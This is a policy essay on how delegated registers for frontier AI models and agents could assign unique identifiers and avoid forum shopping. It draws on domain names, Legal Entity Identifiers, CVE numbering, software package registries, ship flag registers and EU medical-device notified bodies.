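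Some governments are interested in such a body. In September 2026, Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards and enable verification (*Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, The Straits Times). The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign. Without them, a root authority would have no direct power over most of the developers it is meant to cover.

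### Two proposals for registering agents

The most detailed recent proposals for delegated registers concern AI agents, not models. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes registering every agent that takes consequential actions to a responsible person or company. Under its proposal, a government could run the register itself or mandate an accredited independent one. With an independent register, the government would set the accreditation conditions and the technical requirements for working with other systems, such as the national digital identity scheme, but would not have to build or fund the register.

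The registrar would have to be independent of every company that operates or deploys AI agents, and would owe duties of independence, accuracy and confidentiality to a court or regulator. The public could look up an agent but not search for its owner by name. The register would record each agent's identity and changes in its ownership or legal status. Detailed records of what agents did would stay in separate private systems. The paper leaves open whether the registrar must also be independent of the companies that run those systems.

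That is an important gap, because a registrar that also sold record-keeping services would have a reason to please its customers. The technical standards have a similar problem. Most of the authors work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the design and currently maintains the protocols. A government could replace the registry software, but it would still depend on the protocols' maintainer to specify them and certify compatible products. Simulations of the system are under way, but the authors have not yet reported how much it reduces harm.

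*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared index for agents, called NANDA, that would connect many registers into a "quilt". Each record would take up no more than 120 bytes, enough for an agent's identifier and links to more information. A signed document stored elsewhere would describe what the agent can do and how to reach it, so agents could update these details without changing the index.

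Companies and governments could choose how much to reveal. A company might list each of its agents in the index, or list only itself and direct enquiries to its own register. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes one company register, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which automatically includes agents built with certain Microsoft tools. The index would not need to authenticate or govern the agents in a company's register.

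This freedom has drawbacks. Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that the index would have lower-quality information about agents that companies control closely. *TessIndex* (2026), which presents a rival system, objects that NANDA does not fully define how to tie an agent to its owner or who has authority over a record. These weaknesses are tolerable in a search tool but serious for an official trying to find out who is responsible for a dangerous agent.

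*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) compares NANDA with a directory that files each record under a fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing a record changes its fingerprint, so tampering is easy to detect. NANDA's separate registers make it clearer who owns each record. If one organisation's register proved unreliable, others could ban it without getting the whole network to agree.

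Singapore is now considering how much of this work to leave to industry. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether the internet's domain name system could help identify AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*. The results will help the government decide whether it needs a national registry. Tin Pei Ling, the member of parliament who proposed one, wants it to use open standards so it could connect with other countries' systems, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*. In October the companies demonstrated a way to verify agents during transactions across separate platforms.

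### What carries over to models

Much of NANDA's design is meant to handle huge numbers of agents and constant change. Raskar and colleagues expect billions or even trillions of agents, some of which would change network address every few seconds, and they want to revoke an agent's credentials in less than a second. Frontier models change far less often, and a government can update a list of them with an ordinary database.

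A small shared index would still be useful. National registers could agree to publish each model's name, developer, identifier and status, along with the name of the register that holds its full entry. Belmar's officials could then find Osprey in the index and ask Arden for the confidential test results. This would combine mutual recognition with a shared index without requiring any country to put its developers' secrets into a common database.

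Fingerprints suit open-weight models particularly well because anyone with the file can compute one. Cloudmere could check that the Osprey file it downloaded was exactly the one Northlake registered. But a fingerprint would not link Osprey Bio to Osprey, since any fine-tuning changes the file, so the register would still need a field naming the model each derivative was made from.

The independence rule also carries over, so a registrar for frontier models should not belong to or depend on the companies whose models it registers. But making someone responsible for each agent only partly carries over to open-weight models, because Northlake can answer for the file it released but does not know who is running every copy.

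### Does the small number of developers make delegation unnecessary?

A frontier register would have few enough entries for one office to handle, so the usual practical reason for delegating registration does not apply. If 30 developers around the world each had five model families and confirmed every entry twice a year, they would make 300 routine filings a year, or about six a week. China's national office completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, about fifteen a week, and each needed a technical review. A small national team could therefore manage a frontier register, at least if it only had to check that entries were complete.

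The workload would grow quickly if the register also covered less powerful models, modified versions or finished products. China already leaves many of these to local offices. Delegating them makes sense, especially if the root authority sets the classification and takes over any case where a modification may have created a dangerous ability. Osprey Bio would go to the root authority under this rule, even though it came from a small firm that used very little compute.

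Borders limit each government's authority even when there are few developers. Arden would still have no power over Tern if Osprey and Osprey Bio were the only two models in the world. But having few developers makes cooperation easier, because governments could compare a few dozen important entries by hand while they worked out common standards.

The small number of frontier developers also makes competing private registrars a riskier choice. If twelve developers were split equally among three registrars, each registrar would have four customers, and losing one would cost it about a quarter of its fees. The registrar would then find it hard to reject an incomplete entry from a developer that could switch to a competitor.

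## How can several registers avoid giving conflicting names?

If several registrars enter models, two of them may give different models the same name or enter the same model twice. Whoever keeps a single register can check each new entry against the existing list, but separate registers need a shared rule about who may assign which names. A "namespace" is the engineering term for a set of names in which each name may refer to only one thing. If each register is its own namespace, "Heron" could be unique in Arden's register and still name an unrelated model in Corvia's.

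Such a mix-up matters most when officials suspend a model. Cloudmere's engineers in Belmar would have to work out which files to stop running, and they might shut down a harmless model and leave the dangerous one online.

### How model names go wrong

Engineers rely partly on names to find models to reuse, but *Naming Practices of Pre-Trained Models in Hugging Face* (Jiang, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that developers do not always choose names well. One name often covers several models. For example, Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, offers several under the name "deepseek-r1". The largest is DeepSeek's R1, but the smaller ones are models from Alibaba and Meta that DeepSeek retrained on R1's answers. An official would learn little about these smaller models from R1's test results.

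A product name can also start to refer to a newer version without the customer noticing. Until October 2024, requests to OpenAI for "gpt-4o" returned a version dated May 2024. After that, the same requests returned a version dated August, though customers could still get the May version by using its dated name. If a register recorded only the short name, nobody could tell from the entry which version officials had assessed.

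The opposite problem is one model with two identifiers, because an official might suspend one entry and never find the other. The model-sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models built to imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users uploaded some of them again to Hugging Face, another such site, with names like "Test model" that didn't show what the models did.

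Names can also pass to new owners. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. In 2025 Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an author deleted an account, anyone could register its name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that a newcomer could then publish a malicious model under a name that other people's software still relied on. A register therefore has to keep old names out of use permanently. A rule against duplicates would not have prevented the problem, because each name referred to only one model at any given time.

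Finally, someone can register a name they have no right to. If a stranger registered "Northlake" before the real company did, every name in the register would still be unique, but the uniqueness rule would prevent the company from registering under its own name.

### Domain names: one list for each ending

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, coordinates the internet's domain names. It contracts with the registries that run generic endings such as .com and .org. Each ending has one registry, which keeps the only authoritative list of names with that ending. Verisign keeps the list for .com. The public buys names from registrars, companies that ICANN accredits to sell them.

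If two customers ask different registrars for northlake.com at almost the same moment, both registrars send the request to Verisign, which accepts whichever arrives first. This lets registrars compete without selling the same name to both customers.

Countries and territories have their own two-letter domain endings, such as .uk for the United Kingdom and .ai for Anguilla. The local manager mostly decides who may register a name and how to settle disputes, and ICANN has little say. So northlake.com and northlake.ai can belong to different companies. The full addresses are unique, but a customer who remembers only "Northlake" may reach the wrong company. National model registers would have the same problem if people left out the part of a model's identifier that shows which register issued it.

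Registrars generally don't check whether a buyer has any right to a name. ICANN's remedy is the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy of 1999, which binds everyone who registers a name with a generic ending. (Some countries use it too, while others have their own procedures.) To win, a trademark owner must prove that:

- the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark
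- the holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name
- the holder registered the name and is using it in bad faith.

A panel can cancel the registration or transfer the name to the trademark owner, but it cannot award damages. The registrar carries out the decision after ten business days unless the holder goes to court.

The first case under the policy concerned worldwrestlingfederation.com. A man registered it in October 1999 and three days later offered to sell it to the World Wrestling Federation for $1,000. In January 2000 the panel ordered him to hand it over. The procedure was fairly quick, but the rightful owner had to notice the problem and bring a case. A registrar of AI models could do better by confirming a developer's identity before assigning a name. These checks would be far too expensive for 370 million domain names, but not for a few dozen developers.

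Domain names are a poor template for permanent records in that an expired name can go to a new owner. When an owner lets a name with a generic ending such as .com expire and the registrar deletes it, the owner has 30 days to recover it. After that, it soon becomes available to anyone. If a model register worked this way, an old safety report about Heron could be linked to somebody else's model.

### Legal Entity Identifiers: prefixes and a central check

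After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted a reliable way to identify the companies behind financial transactions. The result was the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code. A committee of public authorities, the LEI ROC, oversees the system. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit organisation, runs it and accredits the bodies that issue codes. Some issuers serve one country and others serve the whole world. In June 2026 there were 39 issuers and 3,357,829 records, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026).

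An issuer may never give a company's code to another company, even after the original company has closed, and no company may hold two codes. The ban on sharing codes is easy to enforce because each issuer has its own four-character prefix, so two issuers cannot create the same code by accident.

Stopping a company from getting two codes is harder, because it could apply to two issuers under slightly different names. Issuers therefore have to submit every record to a central check before publishing it. According to GLEIF's *Check for Duplicates Dictionary* (2021), the software first looked for the same code, and then for the same registration number in the same business registry. A matching registration number can reveal a duplicate even if the names are completely different.

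Next, the software compared names, ignoring capital letters and treating "LLC" and "Limited Liability Company" as the same. It also looked for near matches. One measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from 1. "Flux Project" and "Flex Project" differ by one character out of twelve, so they score 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. The software dropped name matches between companies from different countries, since these are usually different companies.

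The check also covers applications that other issuers have not yet published, so two issuers dealing with the same company will find out about each other. Manolova reported in *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (July 2026) that GLEIF had added AI to the process, which now also compares details such as addresses and company creation dates.

GLEIF built this check to deal with duplicate entries, a problem that predates the LEI. A forerunner of the system contained about 600 duplicates, less than 1% of the total, according to A-Team Insight. At the time, one industry expert warned that duplicates would become harder to prevent as more issuers joined without central coordination. By June 2026 GLEIF had marked 6,448 records as duplicates, or 0.19% of the total. That is a good result for 39 issuers, though the figure excludes duplicates that nobody has found.

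### When an issuer closes or a record lapses

A company can move its record to another issuer and keep its code. The prefix therefore shows which issuer first assigned the code, not which one manages it now.

When the US financial services company DTCC closed its LEI business in 2023, GLEIF had to move DTCC's records to other issuers. DTCC managed 398,074 active codes, 17.1% of the world total, according to A-Team Insight. GLEIF divided them by region among seven issuers in less than four weeks. Customers could not choose their new issuer until the transfer was over, but every code stayed the same, as DTCC's *GMEI Exit Rationale and Transfer Process* (2023) explained. A small number of records did not move, according to GLEIF's *LEI Issuers*.

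DTCC passed on the documents that authorised people to act for a company, but not the other files that customers had uploaded as evidence for their records, so the new issuers sometimes had to ask for those files again. For frontier models, they could include safety tests that a developer would prefer the registry not to have. A root authority should therefore require registrars to deposit copies of their evidence somewhere secure from the start.

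Companies are supposed to confirm their details every year, but many do not. In June 2026, 35% of all records (1,178,297) had lapsed. A lapsed code still refers to the same company, but nobody has recently confirmed its address or owners. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) gives a renewal rate of 89.8% for Japan and a non-renewal rate of 97.8% for China. A-Team Insight offers a likely explanation for the poor overall rate: regulators often require companies to get a code but not to renew it. New York's two-year renewal rule for developers is better in this respect because renewal is a legal duty.

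### What the check digits can catch

The last two characters of an LEI are check digits, which help computers detect typing errors. ISO's *Financial services — Legal entity identifier (LEI)* (2019) sets out the calculation. GLEIF has a code of its own, 506700GE1G29325QX363, printed in GLEIF's *Der Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)*. Its check digits are 63, and anyone can confirm them as follows:

1. Take the first 18 characters, 506700GE1G29325QX3.
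2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. Here G becomes 16, E becomes 14, Q becomes 26 and X becomes 33. The result is 50670016141162932526333.
3. Add two zeros to the end, which gives 5067001614116293252633300.
4. Divide by 97. The remainder is 35.
5. Subtract the remainder from 98. The answer is 63, which matches.

A computer can check a complete code more quickly. It converts the letters in the 20-character code to numbers, divides the resulting number by 97 and checks that the remainder is 1. If a clerk swaps the 9 and the 3 in the middle of GLEIF's code and types 506700GE1G23925QX363, the remainder is 8 and the computer rejects the code.

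The calculation catches typing errors but can't detect false claims. A fraudster could choose any 18 characters, do the same arithmetic and produce a correctly formed code for a company that does not exist. A real company could also use another company's code. To detect either, someone has to look up the code and compare the record with other evidence.

### Software vulnerabilities: blocks of numbers

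Security researchers need to know whether two warnings concern the same software flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2026-40520. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has run the programme since 1999, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it. The list grew from 321 entries in 1999 to more than 300,000 in 2026 (Rijo, *CVE*, 2026). Over 67,000 of them appeared between January and mid-September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise*, 2026).

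MITRE could not number so many flaws alone. CPO Magazine (2025) counted 460 numbering authorities, many of them software companies that number flaws in their own products. Each has a defined scope, and the authority whose scope best fits a flaw normally gets the first chance to number it. Board members call this the "right of refusal" in We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a discussion of the 2024 rules. Bodies called roots supervise groups of authorities. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, a root may add its own rules only if they do not conflict with the common ones, and only the CVE Board can grant exceptions.

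Numbering authorities reserve numbers in blocks, so they don't have to ask MITRE for each one. Unlike an LEI, a CVE number does not show who assigned it. If an authority loses its status, it returns its unused numbers and the programme marks them as rejected, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

Blocks stop two authorities from giving different flaws the same number, but the authorities can still give one flaw two numbers. Flaws don't have registration numbers as companies do, so someone has to work out whether two descriptions describe the same flaw. According to MITRE's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, mistakes usually happen because authorities don't research how two programs are related, don't talk to each other, or mistype something.

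GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reserved CVE-2026-41410 in April 2026 for a flaw that turned out to have a number already. The programme kept the duplicate entry, which since 13 May has carried a note to use CVE-2026-40520 instead (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-41410 REJECTED*, 2026). Anyone who finds the wrong number in an old report can therefore still reach the right entry.

Most mistakes are caught before publication. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 1,648 rejected CVE numbers for 2025, of which 1,545 had never been published. Only 85 of about 40,000 records were rejected after publication without first being disputed. These figures include other kinds of error, so the number of known duplicates is even lower.

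AI may make duplicates more common because researchers using similar models can find the same flaw at about the same time. In August 2026 the CVE Board asked a small group to review duplicates and other problems that AI-assisted research raises.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, anyone who disputes an entry must start with the authority responsible for it. If the parties cannot agree, the case goes to the roots above that authority, and the Council of Roots can make a final decision. Separate national registers would have no such body to make a final decision.

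### The 2025 funding scare

The CVE programme has hundreds of numbering authorities but depends on one government contract. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reports that CISA extended the contract by 11 months in April 2025, just before it was due to expire. CISA later insisted that the cause was "a contract administration issue", not a lack of money. Security teams around the world realised that one agency's paperwork could stop the whole programme from adding entries.

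The security company Tenable reserved enough numbers to keep disclosing flaws during an interruption, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the MITRE CVE Program Expiration and Renewal*. Reserved blocks are useful in an emergency, but they eventually run out. A computer security centre in Luxembourg set up an alternative called GCVE, in which each numbering authority has its own prefix and sets its own policies. No central office has to hand out blocks, but authorities with different policies may disagree about what counts as one flaw.

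Brumfield's (2026) *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the expiry date that caused the panic. But even the CVE Board has not seen the new terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. Delegating the entries does not help much if everything still depends on one budget, so a root authority for AI models should have several funders, or at least a published plan for who takes over if its money runs out.

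### What software package registries learned

Programmers build software from packages of code that other people have published. Package registries have dealt with deleted and disputed names for years. The best-known failure began in 2016, when the messaging company Kik wanted the name "kik" on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, but a programmer was already using it. When npm gave the name to the company, he withdrew all his packages. One of them, left-pad, was only 11 lines long, but thousands of projects depended on it and stopped working. npm restored the package and later restricted removals.

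In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) draw on this incident in designing a registry of AI agents. Each entry would have a status, such as active, deprecated or revoked, with a date and a reason. The registry would record changes in a log that people could add to but not edit. Searches would normally leave out revoked agents, but their records would remain. A model register could keep a similar log.

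On the package registry npm, nobody can reuse a version number, even after deleting that version. On Maven Central, a registry for Java code, a publisher must prove that it controls northlake.com before using the prefix com.northlake. This keeps out most impostors, but it relies on domain names, which can change owners.

Pautsch and colleagues also recommend identifiers that work across registries, modelled on the "package URL". For example, pkg:npm/left-pad@1.3.0 gives the registry, the package and the exact version, so someone who sees it in a report knows which left-pad the author meant.

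### An identifier for a frontier model

A model register could combine the best parts of these systems. Suppose Arden's registrar gives the second version of Heron this identifier:

ARD1-80417-003-02-5be19a…d07c

| Part | Meaning | Who provides it | Conflict it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD1 | Arden's registrar | The root authority | Two registrars creating the same identifier |
| 80417 | Northlake | The registrar, after confirming the company's identity | Confusion between developers with similar names, and registration by an impostor |
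| 003 | The Heron family | The registrar | Confusion between two of Northlake's model families |
| 02 | The second version | The developer, under the registrar's rules | An old test result appearing to apply to a new version |
| 5be19a…d07c | A hash of the weights (shortened here) | The developer | Two different files passing as the same version, and the same file going unnoticed under two names |

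A cryptographic hash is the kind of fingerprint described earlier for open-weight models. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Civitai already identifies its models by their SHA-256 hashes, which stay the same when a user renames a file.

Hashes would make duplicate model entries much easier to find than duplicate entries for companies or software flaws. If Northlake registered Osprey in Arden and Cloudmere registered the same file in Belmar, a shared index could match the two hashes immediately. The registrars could then keep one identifier and point the other to it, as the CVE programme does.

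But the hash can change even when the weights do not, such as when a developer saves them in a different format or splits them into more files. The root authority would have to specify which files to include and how to arrange them before calculating the hash. A compressed copy would need its own version number and a link to the original, even if officials did not regard it as a new model. Officials also cannot use a hash to recognize a copy that someone has altered slightly to disguise it.

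Northlake could publish Heron's hash without revealing its weights. For a closed model, however, outsiders have no file to compare with the hash, so they would have to trust Northlake or rely on an inspector.

The developer and family codes are numbers because names change. ISO requires an LEI to contain "no embedded intelligence", meaning that the code should contain no facts about the company. The model identifier partly breaks this rule because it shows the registrar, developer and family. If Northlake sold Heron to Cloudmere, the identifier would still contain Northlake's number. The registrar should leave the identifier unchanged and record the new owner in the entry, because changing it would break references to it in contracts and safety reports.

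Product names need a separate list with dates. An entry might show that "Heron" meant version 02 until 14 April and version 03 from then on. The hospital that tested Heron in March could see that it was now using a different version. Northlake would have to report each switch, and its software could include the full identifier with every answer so customers would not need to look it up.

For everyday use, people could leave out the hash and write ARD1-80417-003-02. The registrar could add two check digits to this short form, calculated as in an LEI, to catch typing errors in contracts and official orders.

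### One identifier, two classifications

A unique identifier ensures that two registries are referring to the same model, but they may still disagree about how dangerous it is. For example, Corvia and Belmar could use the same identifier for Osprey Bio and still put it in different classes.

People can disagree about how serious a software flaw is even when they all use the same identifier for it. In 2023 the US National Vulnerability Database rated CVE-2020-19909, a flaw in the data-transfer program curl, at 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Curl's lead developer said it was an ordinary bug with no effect on security, and the database later cut the score to 3.3. The security researcher Douglas McKee warns in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that businesses can no longer safely treat a CVE record and the data added to it as one reliable source.

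The identifier does make such disagreements easier to find. Belmar's officials could look up Osprey Bio, see Corvia's decision and ask for the reasons. This would work best if each entry recorded who classified the model, when, on what evidence and under which version of the rules. Corvia might have tested an earlier version of the model, or might not have tested for biological knowledge.

The registries would need the same criteria and comparable tests to classify models the same way. They might still disagree about a difficult case, so they would also need someone with authority to decide it. Governments could agree on a common identifier long before they agreed on any of that, because they could share one without changing their laws on which models are allowed.

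## What happens when some gatekeepers are laxer than others?

If Corvia puts Osprey Bio in its general class and Belmar would call the same model high-hazard, Tern has good reason to file in Corvia. Lawyers call it forum shopping when an applicant chooses the registry or auditor that seems likely to be most lenient. It can work even if every registrar is honest and equally careful, because a developer that can reapply after each refusal gets several chances to benefit from a mistake.

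The risk from a lax registrar depends on how much judgement it exercises. If it only checks whether a form is complete, it might let a developer leave out awkward answers, but a registrar that classifies models can make the much worse mistake of listing Osprey Bio as harmless.

### Ten chances to find one mistake

Suppose ten registries examine models for dangerous abilities, and each wrongly accepts 5% of the unsafe ones. Tern submits an unsafe model to one registry and, if it is refused, tries the next. If the registries' errors are independent, the probability that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so Tern has about a 40% chance of getting the model accepted somewhere, even though each registry rejects 95% of unsafe models.

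| Situation | Calculation | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Tern may apply to only one registry | 0.05 | 5% |
| Tern may try all ten, and their errors are independent | 1 − 0.95^10 | 40% |
| After the first refusal, the other nine look harder and halve their error rate | 1 − 0.95 × 0.975^9 | 24% |
| All ten always make the same mistakes | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2% of unsafe models fool every registry, and the remaining errors are independent | 0.02 + 0.98 × (1 − 0.969^10) | 28% |
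| One registry accepts 30% of unsafe models and the other nine accept 5% | 1 − 0.70 × 0.95^9 | 56% |
| Competition for customers raises every registry's error rate to 10% | 1 − 0.90^10 | 65% |

Sharing refusals helps because a registry that knows about an earlier refusal can ask for the reasons and test for the same weakness. If the first refusal bound every registry, Tern's chance would fall back to 5%, but a developer whose safe model was refused by mistake could not get it approved elsewhere.

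Correlated errors also make forum shopping less useful. If all ten registries run the same test, a model that fails at one will fail at the others. The drawback is that a second registry won't catch a model that the first wrongly passed.

One very lax registry does a lot of damage while barely changing the average error rate. In the sixth row of the table, the average is only 7.5%, but a developer that knew which registry was lax would apply there first and have a 30% chance of being accepted. The table also leaves out what Tern might learn from each refusal about making its next application look better.

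Application fees would hardly discourage a frontier developer from trying several registries. Applying to all ten at $100,000 each would cost $1 million, a small sum beside the cost of training. Fees have more influence on the registrar, which wants its customers to return. Charging the same for a refusal as for an acceptance removes the immediate reward for leniency, but a developer can still take its next model elsewhere.

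The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the regulator made several changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

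### Does competition really lower standards?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), which examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State. The stations could not compete on price, but most also did repairs, so a satisfied customer could bring in a lot of later work. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this meant the station passed roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect.

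To check whether busy areas simply had better mechanics or newer cars, Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that tested only the vehicles of one organisation, such as a police force, and had no customers to lose. Nearby rivals made no difference to these stations' pass rates. Competition also had little effect on cars from 2001 onwards, for which stricter test rules made a common form of cheating harder. New stations, which had to win customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

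Competition therefore seems to lower standards where customers want leniency and the tester can provide it unnoticed. Both conditions could hold for frontier models, since safety tests leave more room for judgement than emissions tests do. Stricter rules alone may not help. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after a state tightened its emissions limits.

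Credit ratings provide more mixed evidence. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the grade. Before 2008, banks that turned home loans into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the agency with the most favourable one. A few banks brought in much of the business, so a strict agency risked losing a lot of it. Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to thousands of these securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83% of the AAA securities from 2006 had been downgraded.

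Forum shopping was one cause. The agencies also shared the mistaken belief that house prices would not fall sharply across the country at once, so consulting another agency would not have revealed the problem.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third large agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for differences between industries. Perhaps Fitch had grown most in industries where ratings were already high. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found signs that a smaller agency, DBRS, was lenient in order to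 win business, although pressure from regulators weakened its incentive to do so.

A newer dispute concerns private ratings, which only the investor who pays for them can see. US insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, so a higher rating saves them money. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that life insurers' privately rated investments grew tenfold to $478 billion by 2025. When the capital rules changed, the insurers that lost most from the change increased their use of private ratings more than the others did. This suggests that confidentiality was not their only motive.

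Drexler and Polacek also found that privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The difference was equivalent to about one notch (a step on the rating scale) overall, and three notches among the safer "investment grade" bonds. Buyers demanded a higher return on privately rated bonds partly because they are harder to sell, so the extra return alone would overstate how inflated the ratings are.

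The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates US state regulators, compared its staff's grades for 109 securities with later private ratings. The private ratings averaged about three notches higher, but the NAIC retracted the report after the industry objected, according to The Royal Gazette. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports a gap of 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. Researchers at Columbia Business School reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 (Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says*). The rating agency KBRA, which has a commercial interest in the matter, replied the next day with *Private Credit* (2026), subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing".

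### Ships: published records and invented registers

Shipowners can usually choose which country registers their ships. Open registers accept foreign owners and earn fees from them. The country of registration, or flag state, must enforce safety rules on board, so the owner of a badly maintained ship would prefer a flag state that rarely checks.

Port inspections limit the benefit. Canada and most European coastal countries belong to an agreement called the Paris MoU, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones. Inspectors detained ships in 4.18% of their 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). The report sorts flags into White, Grey and Black Lists by their three-year records. These are some of the results for 2023 to 2025:

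| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama all have large open registers, and American companies run the first two. Delegating registration to a private company that competes for customers has therefore not led to especially poor results there. Ships under White List flags can qualify as low-risk and face fewer inspections, so a register with a good record has something valuable to sell. (The figures are not a random sample of ships, because inspectors concentrate on those that look risky.)

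Published records can also encourage owners to switch gatekeepers. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* followed 7,500 vessels over six years and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and to change classification society, the private body that certifies a ship's condition. Inspectors therefore need to look at a ship's own history as well as its current flag.

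Some shipowners no longer use real registers. By November 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had listed 587 ships under false flags (PortNews, *IMO lists 587 ships under false flags*, 2026). Fraudsters set up websites that imitate a national register, or invent one for a country that has none, and sell forged certificates. The maritime data company Windward counted 22 fraudulent registries in the second quarter, and about 90% of the tankers using them were under Western sanctions (The Maritime Executive, *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*, 2026). One tanker, the Range Vale, falsely claimed the flags of Comoros, Zimbabwe and Sierra Leone in turn (The Maritime Executive, *Madagascar and Landlocked Zimbabwe Warn IMO of False Flags*, 2026). Zimbabwe has no coast and no registrar of ships.

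Vanuatu now puts a unique QR code on every document so that anyone can check it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Vanuatu Alerts of False Flag Impostor and Starts Investigation* (2026). The IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* describes a shared database that marks ships with false flags. In April 2026 the IMO approved guidelines under which a register should confirm that a ship has left its previous register and should supervise any private company that does the register's work. The guidelines are voluntary, according to LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's register.

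Port inspections have little effect on a ship that stays away from well-run ports. The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships pass along its members' coasts without stopping, so its inspectors never board them. For an AI model, the equivalent of a port is a hosting company such as Cloudmere, which could check the register before hosting the model. A developer that ran a model only on its own machines would avoid that check.

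### Medical devices: stricter gatekeepers and longer queues

Before selling a riskier medical device in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has designated. The manufacturer can choose a body in any member state and pays its fees, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. These rules make it easy to shop around for a lenient body. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* made up a hip implant with the same faults as a recalled one, and found a notified body willing to approve it.

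The scandal that did most to change the rules involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and inspected its factory for years, but it announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had noticed that the implants often ruptured. About 300,000 women around the world had received them. Better co-ordination between notified bodies would not have helped, because nobody was testing what went into the implants.

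Liability proved an uncertain remedy. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A Paris appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The EU began to tighten its rules in 2013. Teams from several countries and the European Commission now assess each notified body before designation, and the bodies must make unannounced visits to factories. To limit forum shopping, the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, bars a manufacturer from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment. The manufacturer must also disclose earlier refusals, and a body must tell the others if a manufacturer withdraws before a decision. This closes a loophole, since a company that expects a refusal could otherwise withdraw and start again elsewhere.

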